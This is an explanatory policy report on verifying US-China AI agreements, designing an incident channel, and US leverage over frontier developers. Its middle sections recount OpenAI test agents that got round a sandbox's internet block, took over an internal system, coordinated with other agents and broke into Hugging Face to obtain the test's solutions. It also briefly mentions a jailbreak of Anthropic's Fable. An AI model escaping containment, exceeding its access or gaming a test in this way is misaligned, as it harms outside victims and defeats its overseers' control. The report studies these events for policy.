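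The same condition applies to companies, with a regulator taking the place of the other countries. Under California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, a developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to CalMatters (2025). This is a small loss for a company that raises billions. The Chinese regulator that kept Didi out of app stores for eighteen months threatens a much larger loss, which is how state control lowers *e*.

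Courts, a free press and whistleblowers raise the chance of detection because none of them needs the government's permission to reveal a breach. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cited unnamed sources describing earlier warning signs inside OpenAI before the company had published its full account. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. Fifteen American states told the company to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. California's law also protects employees who assess the risk of critical incidents if they speak out. By the end of August, an official in Beijing could read a free, day-by-day account of the failure, including the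 decisions that embarrassed OpenAI.

These signals expose companies better than they expose governments. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden's leak proved it in 2013, and the government charged him with espionage. If Washington decided to break an AI agreement through a classified programme, the American press and courts might take as long to find out. The West's credibility advantage is therefore larger for *e* than for *d*.

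### What outsiders can already see of Chinese AI

China has no independent courts or free national press, and an engineer who told a foreign government about a violation could go to prison. Outsiders can still examine the models that Chinese developers publish.

Published weights and papers also let outsiders roughly check how much computation a training run used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these figures by six gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> at which China's draft export controls would apply. Outsiders can count the parameters in the downloaded file, but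 they have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens, because training on twice as much text would double the computation without changing the file's size.

This method works only for models that a company has released. A laboratory could publish a modest model and keep a dangerous one for itself or the state. The most capable models may also become harder for outsiders to examine, now that DeepSeek has said it might withhold some weights and Beijing is drafting export controls.

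Foreign intelligence services can look for what companies don't publish by studying satellite images of data centres, tracing chip purchases, intercepting messages and recruiting people inside laboratories. But an agency that shows its evidence may lose its source, and third countries remember that American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 proved false. Intelligence might therefore persuade the American government that China was cheating but fail to persuade anyone else.

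So the claim that China sends no signals is wrong about released models but mostly right about unreleased ones. It is also mostly right about *d*, because a foreign government has few ways to learn of a private order from the Party leadership.

### Methods of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, is the fullest recent survey of verification. It deals with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors must confirm that the work a country declares is what it claims to be and follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing undeclared work at a known or hidden data centre.

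| Method | What it can detect | What a rival may learn | Does it work today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors a claim to test | Where the data centres are, how large they are and when projects run | Yes, as paperwork |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and models a chip has run | Potentially the most, if the protection of secrets fails | Not against a determined state |
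| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Models, data or code, if the tap leaks | No, the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and repeated calculations | Undeclared computing at a known site | How busy the site is, and parts of the training process | Only in part |
| Inspections and interviews | Undeclared equipment and inconsistent accounts | The site's layout, staff and working methods | Yes, if the host agrees |
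| Tests of released models | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Little that users can't already find | Yes, but after release |

Inspectors could use power meters to check whether an operator has declared all its computing work. If a data centre's power use implies that its 10,000 chips were 90% busy for 30 days, they did about 270,000 chip-days of work. If the operator's declared projects add up to only 200,000, it would have to explain the other 70,000. The operator could inflate the declared projects to cover the difference, so inspectors would also pick random segments of the declared training and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the segments were false, rerunning 50 would have a 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%, chance of catching at least one.

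That calculation assumes that repeating a segment always exposes a lie. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data built to fool such tests is an unsolved problem. They expect that a determined state could get round the chip, tap and sensor methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Monitoring features built into chips also pose a political problem, because each side may distrust chips made by the other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether a chip it sold in China contained a back door. American inspectors would be equally suspicious of data from a Huawei chip about its owner's activities. As Chinese developers move to domestic chips, the Chinese government would increasingly supervise the manufacture of the chips used to check its own compliance.

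Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are simple and have many precedents, but that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Loyalty is a serious difficulty in China, and fear may keep people silent just as effectively. An agreement could promise whistleblowers safe ways to report and protection from prosecution, but the government responsible for protecting them might be the one that had broken the agreement.

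Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many ideal verification tools don't exist yet, but argue that countries can often inspect data centres instead. Inspectors can already count chips and read meters. The obstacle is that both governments treat their leading laboratories as strategic assets, and each suspects the other of spying on them. The American dispute with China over copying makes visits by Chinese inspectors especially hard to imagine.

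Some promises are much easier to check than others. A promise to withhold a dangerous model's weights needs almost no checking, because anyone could see if the weights were published. Checking a promise to test models before release requires access to the company's records. Checking a cap on training would require most of the methods in the table and a way to find hidden data centres. Even then, inspectors could confirm the size of a model without learning how it behaves. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was about as large as one that OpenAI was already selling, so a rule based on size alone would probably have treated the two alike.

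### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began to expand its biological weapons programme. The treaty provided for no inspections. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian drug research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but the scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's part in the deaths in 1992.

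The Soviet state had more control over its laboratories than China has over its AI companies, and the state itself broke the promise. In the terms used above, *e* was close to zero and the problem was entirely *d*. The chance of detection was low, and the loss from being caught was also small, since American accusations after 1979 did not end the programme.

A data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is training, just as a vaccine plant can look the same when it is making weapons. But a frontier training run needs thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so it should be harder to hide than a fermenter. The Soviet precedent shows that tight state control is no substitute for inspection, but it doesn't show that Beijing would cheat, and China today is not the Soviet Union of the 1970s. The tainted meat story also matters for the incident channel, because a government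 hiding a programme has to lie about its accidents.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used a sandbox, which was meant to have no open connection to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke in to get them. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

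OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows how slowly the knowledge spread:

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents in training got round the block on internet access | An internal OpenAI team noticed at around that time |
| 27 June | Agents were probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced this to the hacking test and let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory, a software store inside OpenAI | The staff who responded, but their leaders did not grasp how the agents were cooperating |
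| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | Everyone |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it wrote again, because its staff had found stolen Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had left on another company's service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

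The 700 or so attackers were working with other agents. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Even so, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise the agents as its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signals the company had missed or not acted on by then.

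### If the victim had been Chinese

If the agents had broken into a company in Hangzhou instead of Hugging Face, no American official could have told Beijing before 20 July that OpenAI was responsible, because nobody at OpenAI knew. Reuters reported that somebody had alerted the FBI before then, but the FBI would not have known who was behind the attack. In the real case, OpenAI did speak to law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*).

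Meanwhile, Chinese investigators would have seen skilled intruders working through American cloud services. They would have had more than a week to conclude that this was an American intelligence operation. The two companies learned what had happened by sharing information, which a Chinese firm might have been reluctant to do with OpenAI.

OpenAI would have had few legal duties that could lead to a warning. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. An analysis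 for a California State Assembly committee puts the catastrophic level at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in hurt nobody and is not known to have caused anywhere near that much damage.

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes another kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This fits the agents' behaviour better. However, the law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test is one. If the duty applied from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. The state office may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

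Europe's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol's part might have made the incident reportable, but the AI Office has no duty to inform Beijing either.

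The last link would have been missing even under the September agreement, because it doesn't oblige either government to use the channel. In this case, OpenAI's public announcement would have reached Beijing on 21 July anyway. A company that stayed silent could have left China uncertain for much longer.

### With the roles reversed

Suppose AI agents from a Chinese start-up escape during an internal test and break into an American hospital group's network. The hospital group would probably be the first to notice and would call the FBI. For years, American agencies have accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into the networks of power and water companies, which Beijing denies, so they would suspect the Chinese state here too.

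The start-up might take a week to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did. Once it had, China's rules on network incidents could require a report within hours, if officials applied them to damage abroad. Beijing's control would help here, because the government could demand the start-up's logs and, that same day, make it shut down every copy of the agents it ran. The government could not do this to strangers abroad running a downloaded Chinese model, and it might not even know about an attack by their agents.

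Chinese officials would then have to choose whether to tell Washington. The agents might have collected passwords to American systems, which an intelligence service would like to keep. A warning would also invite the accusation that Beijing was disguising an espionage operation as an accident. If an American company's agents had done the same to China, American officials would face the same temptation and suspicion, but would find it harder to keep the secret because the company's employees could talk to reporters.

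Other governments can partly check whether China keeps a promise to warn about incidents, because the victim often knows that something has happened. If Washington later traced the attack to the start-up, it would know that Beijing had either failed to find out or kept quiet. But if the company caught an escape in time, there would be no victim abroad, and only the company and perhaps its government would know about it.

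### Designing the incident channel

The hardest part of setting a threshold for warnings is deciding which incidents should count before anybody gets hurt. Two of the experts VOA interviewed suggested different triggers. Triolo's was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the OpenAI case might never have required a warning under Chan's trigger, but under Triolo's one was arguably due in May, when agents in an unrelated experiment used exposed access keys to create files on Hugging Face.

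A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce more warnings but also reveal more about what each country's models can do. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its public notice that its review had found a small number of other cases in which models used exposed passwords or keys on outside services. Companies would resist reporting every such case to a rival government. But a rule that covered only serious harm could miss the early failures that precede it. One compromise would be to require a short notice whenever an agent escapes its developer's control and enters a foreign system without permission, and details only if the other side finds damage.

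Governments should also use the channel to ask each other questions. In July the victim knew about the attack several days before the developer did. Asking the other government "Is this one of yours?" might have shortened that delay, if that government could make its developers search their logs. Without that power, Washington could only pass the question to OpenAI and wait for an answer.

Domestic reporting duties would have to match the threshold. A channel meant to warn of intrusions can't rely on a Californian rule that applies only after death or injury, or on a European rule that applies only once a model goes on sale. The duty would have to cover unreleased models, and the reporting deadline would have to run from when staff first see an agent outside its limits, which at OpenAI was in late May. A Chinese duty would need the same changes, plus some assurance that companies won't suffer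 for reporting promptly.

A government may not believe a warning even if it arrives on time. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. OpenAI and Hugging Face found a partial answer by comparing stolen keys, a server name and the account that the agents had used for storage, all of which matched. Governments could do the same without revealing how their models work. A match would show where the attack came from, but not what anyone intended. To establish intent, investigators would want the agents' logs, including the task that the developer had set. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish such records. But logs can contain hacking methods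 and could be forged by a state.

These comparisons need engineers in both countries. Triolo suggested that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The United States could use CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose staff know how models behave but have no power to demand a company's logs. China might use its national computer emergency response centre, which already handles cyber incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that word of an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. The engineers would therefore also need a fast way to alert them.

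The history of hotlines only modestly supports this. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow diplomatic messages were, and Lawfare notes that leaders used it during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Call me maybe*, an investigation for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence on whether such links work. China's record is worse. According to War on the Rocks, it has agreed to several crisis links with the United States but rarely uses them in a crisis.

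Part of the reason may be that a minister who answers a call during a crisis has to say something about blame, while an engineer can confirm that a list of stolen keys is genuine without doing so. The two governments could find out whether Beijing will answer that kind of technical call by running drills with invented incidents before a real one occurs.

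## What leverage the US government has over AI developers

The US government can reliably promise other governments only what it can get OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to do. It can use a legal power that courts will enforce, offer or withdraw government contracts, or apply informal pressure by making a request and leaving the company to guess what will happen if it refuses. In 2026 it tried all three on frontier developers, with very different results.

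### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the administration's main policy on frontier models, an executive order, on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. He had delayed an earlier version because he feared it would hinder the American lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can't create new legal duties for private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power.

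The order's text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
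3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals and banks can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order's threshold concerns only hacking, so a model useless to hackers but helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the NSA's double role, because its director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check.

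Every step of the process is voluntary for the developer. Under section 3(c), officials can't read the process as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing. But section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

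### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

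At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from both models unless the company first obtained an export licence. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

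| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff, and exempts Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

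Export lawyers call this kind of letter "is-informed", because the department privately informs a company that it needs a licence for some activity. Commerce sends these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but it had never sent one this broad. Commerce can also send them without much consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, according to S&P Global's report on the hearing (2026).

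Commerce gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its export regulations also let it demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, finds both uses novel, for several reasons:

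- Commerce had previously sought to control a model's weights or source code, but never the model itself.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it lacks that power now.
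- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The controls ended within weeks, so the legal theory behind them remains largely untested.

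The controls ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also reports that the government's testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models before release, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common standard for the industry. Lutnick then announced that the controls "are withdrawn", citing an evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

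The original danger probably did not justify a recall. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that every one could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but the government could check it easily because many of those models were on sale. Kessler told the committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* instead attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Sacks and Bessent. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, but its findings seem to have had little effect.

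If Transformer is right, the US government can stop a model but has no dependable way of deciding when it should. That would weaken an American promise to withhold dangerous models, since other countries would want to know that the decision would depend on evidence of danger and not on a quarrel in the White House.

One US department took a leading product off the market worldwide with a letter, three days after the product's release and without a court order or a vote in Congress. China's regulator acted about as quickly against Didi, and its action lasted much longer. But the American shutdown was total only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. A developer that verified nationality could comply with the same letter while still selling the model to Americans and using it internally, as long as only Americans had access.

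### Does the voluntary framework amount to licensing?

On 26 June, the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos, OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but the government had asked for a limited preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government is not known to have used any legal power over OpenAI, but when it made the request, OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product for two weeks.

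When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if developers did not follow the process in the June order.

The administration finished the details of that route at the beginning of August and presented them to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish it. It was still secret in September, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no sign of when it might be made public. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. But Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra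 model and that the process was "productive".

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which of its employees could use it and log their access. Several officials from different agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

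The framework excludes models with open weights, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding them. The exclusion may do little harm while the strongest American models are closed, but an open-weight release is the only kind that no government can reverse.

Adam Conner, writing for Lawfare in October, called all this a "de facto AI model licensing system" (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). He makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, cooperation is hardly voluntary any more, because the action against Anthropic showed every developer what could happen if it refused.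 Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one.

There is a good case against this reading. Under a licensing law, releasing a model without permission is itself an offence, but a company that ignored the framework would break no rule. To stop the release, the government would have to send another letter based on the same disputed legal theory, and the company could then sue, perhaps successfully. Taking part also does not prove that a company felt threatened. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years before the order, and OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's role. The government is publicly known to have held back only two companies' models, both for less than three weeks.

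Conner seems right about the incentives of the handful of companies that build the strongest closed models. Few would launch one against the administration's wishes so soon after June. This gives the president real leverage, but it is a poor basis for a promise to another country. A Chinese official could read a licensing law and ask whether the United States was applying it. Nobody outside the process can do that with a secret framework, and the next president could drop it without telling anyone. Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework prevents sharing models with foreign governments, so an American negotiator may be unable to say what even an ally would be allowed to see.

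Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Conner imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. There is no evidence that this has happened. Other governments still have reason to care, because a company could win an exemption from a safety promise in the same way.

### The Pentagon as a customer

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

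Hegseth made this formal on 3 March by finding that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, contractors had to certify their compliance, and officials had normally reserved the label for foreign adversaries.

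The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the first statute defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August, a federal district court in California held that this definition did not describe a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, and set aside the designation made under that statute.

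The second statute covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic therefore stood, although the California designation did not. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

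The Pentagon won the power in court to stop buying Claude and to keep it out of its contractors' military work. It is not known to have won the concession it wanted from Anthropic, which kept its two restrictions and went on selling to businesses and the public. The contract was probably a small part of Anthropic's income, since the company said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. The ban on use by contractors may have cost Anthropic more, but it applied only to their work for the Pentagon.

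The exclusion may have affected Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic itself. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, and Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. A government can influence other companies by punishing one, provided at least one of the others is willing to take the work.

What the government achieves with its buying power also depends on what it wants. The Pentagon used its buying power to get fewer restrictions on a model. A different administration could refuse to buy any model that had not passed safety tests, and developers that wanted government business would probably run the tests. But a developer could still sell an untested model to everyone else. The appeals court's reasoning might also discourage developers from building safeguards into military products, because training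 a model to refuse a task can now count as manipulating it.

The government also needs these companies. In March it called Anthropic a supply chain risk, but in late June it approved Anthropic's strongest model for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

### The Accord and the agencies behind it

The one-page White House Accord of 29 September contains four commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company would monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, an outside auditor would assess it, and an independent committee of the board would oversee both. Trump called the promises "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding"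 voluntary controls* (2026). The text mentions turning them into law only as a step that may make sense "over time".

The promise to monitor during training is useful because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before their main model was on sale. But the auditor and the board committee both answer to the company, and none of the four commitments requires the company to tell the government when something goes wrong.

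The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could get them into legal trouble because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Private plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged plan to coordinate the pace of AI development. If the government wants its companies to slow down together, it may need to protect them from antitrust liability.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could give the Accord some legal force. It can act against companies that deceive the public, and has often done so when a company broke its own privacy policy. A developer that advertised an outside audit and never held one might face a similar case. The FTC can also make companies answer questions under oath. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI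 and other developers, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The FTC has announced no findings, so it is too early to count the inquiry as control. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures, as a remedy for deceiving customers. The FTC has no general mandate to decide whether a model is too dangerous to exist.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States in the lead. Its other leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its known tasks are to consult and write, and Trump's announcement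 gave it no new power over companies. It might still make the government's decisions more consistent than in June, when one department acted alone.

None of the four leaders comes from CAISI, which has the government's most experienced model testers. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year. According to Transformer, the UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while other estimates put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the UK AISI's.

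The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent head.

Outsiders also cannot see CAISI's recent work. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the new executive order (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Five months later it was still not publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally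 to a White House office, according to the version of the same report in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

CAISI continues to test models internally, and a security agency may have good reasons not to publish a list of what a model can attack. But nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to act on CAISI's advice. If its findings are also secret and pass through a White House that wants the United States to win the race with China, foreign governments will have little reason to accept them as proof that an American model is safe.

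### What the states require

The binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states:

- California's law, with its safety frameworks and 15-day incident reports, has applied since 1 January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026. They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred.
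- Illinois has gone further than the other two on outside checks by requiring safety audits.

In the autumn of 2026, California adopted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. This might help with a weakness of the White House Accord, which lets companies choose an auditor who doesn't meet any public standard.

The states have leverage because no frontier developer is likely to give up customers in California and New York to avoid their reporting requirements. But their laws mostly require developers to disclose information, and an alarming report would not give a state regulator the power to stop a training run. The reports also go to state offices, so a federal government that had promised to warn Beijing might have to get the information from officials in California or New York.

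The federal government has also tried to weaken state regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself cannot repeal those laws, but courts could strike them down or Congress could override them. If either happened without a federal replacement, the United States would lose most of the reporting duties that an incident channel could rely on.

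### Could Washington enforce the same three commitments?

The Chinese government could probably enforce promises to report incidents, to withhold a model's weights, and to halt a training run it knew about. The US government's ability to enforce such promises differs for each.

**Reporting an incident.** No general federal law requires AI developers to tell the government when they lose control of a model. Biden's order, since revoked, imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters, and the June order didn't replace either requirement. Anthropic's promise to notify the government doesn't clearly cover an agent that escapes during the company's own tests either, because it concerns jailbreaks and patterns of misuse by customers.

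Once federal officials know about an incident, they can demand records through the FTC, a grand jury or a committee of Congress, but an incident channel depends on someone telling them first. The June order also told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, so a company whose agents attacked someone by accident would have a good defence, but its lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible. For now, federal officials would depend on state reports, voluntary warnings and the victim to learn of an incident.

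Washington can make a company withhold a model, and in June it did so within hours. This works best on a closed model that a company serves to users around the world. It is much weaker against open weights, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. A government letter would have to arrive before the company published the weights, and under the voluntary framework officials don't routinely see open models before release.

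Holding a model back for a year would also be much harder than for 18 days, because the larger loss would give the company strong reason to challenge the government's view that using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control on models with particular technical features. Companies and foreign governments could then see the rule in advance, though its legality would still depend on how courts read the export statute.

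**Halting a training run.** The US government is not publicly known to have ordered a developer to halt a training run, and no statute clearly lets it do so on the grounds that a model might be dangerous. The June letter controlled who could have access to finished models. A similar letter about a model still in training could cut off the foreign researchers working on it, because the government treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. This might force a laboratory with many foreign staff to pause, but one with enough American engineers could continue.

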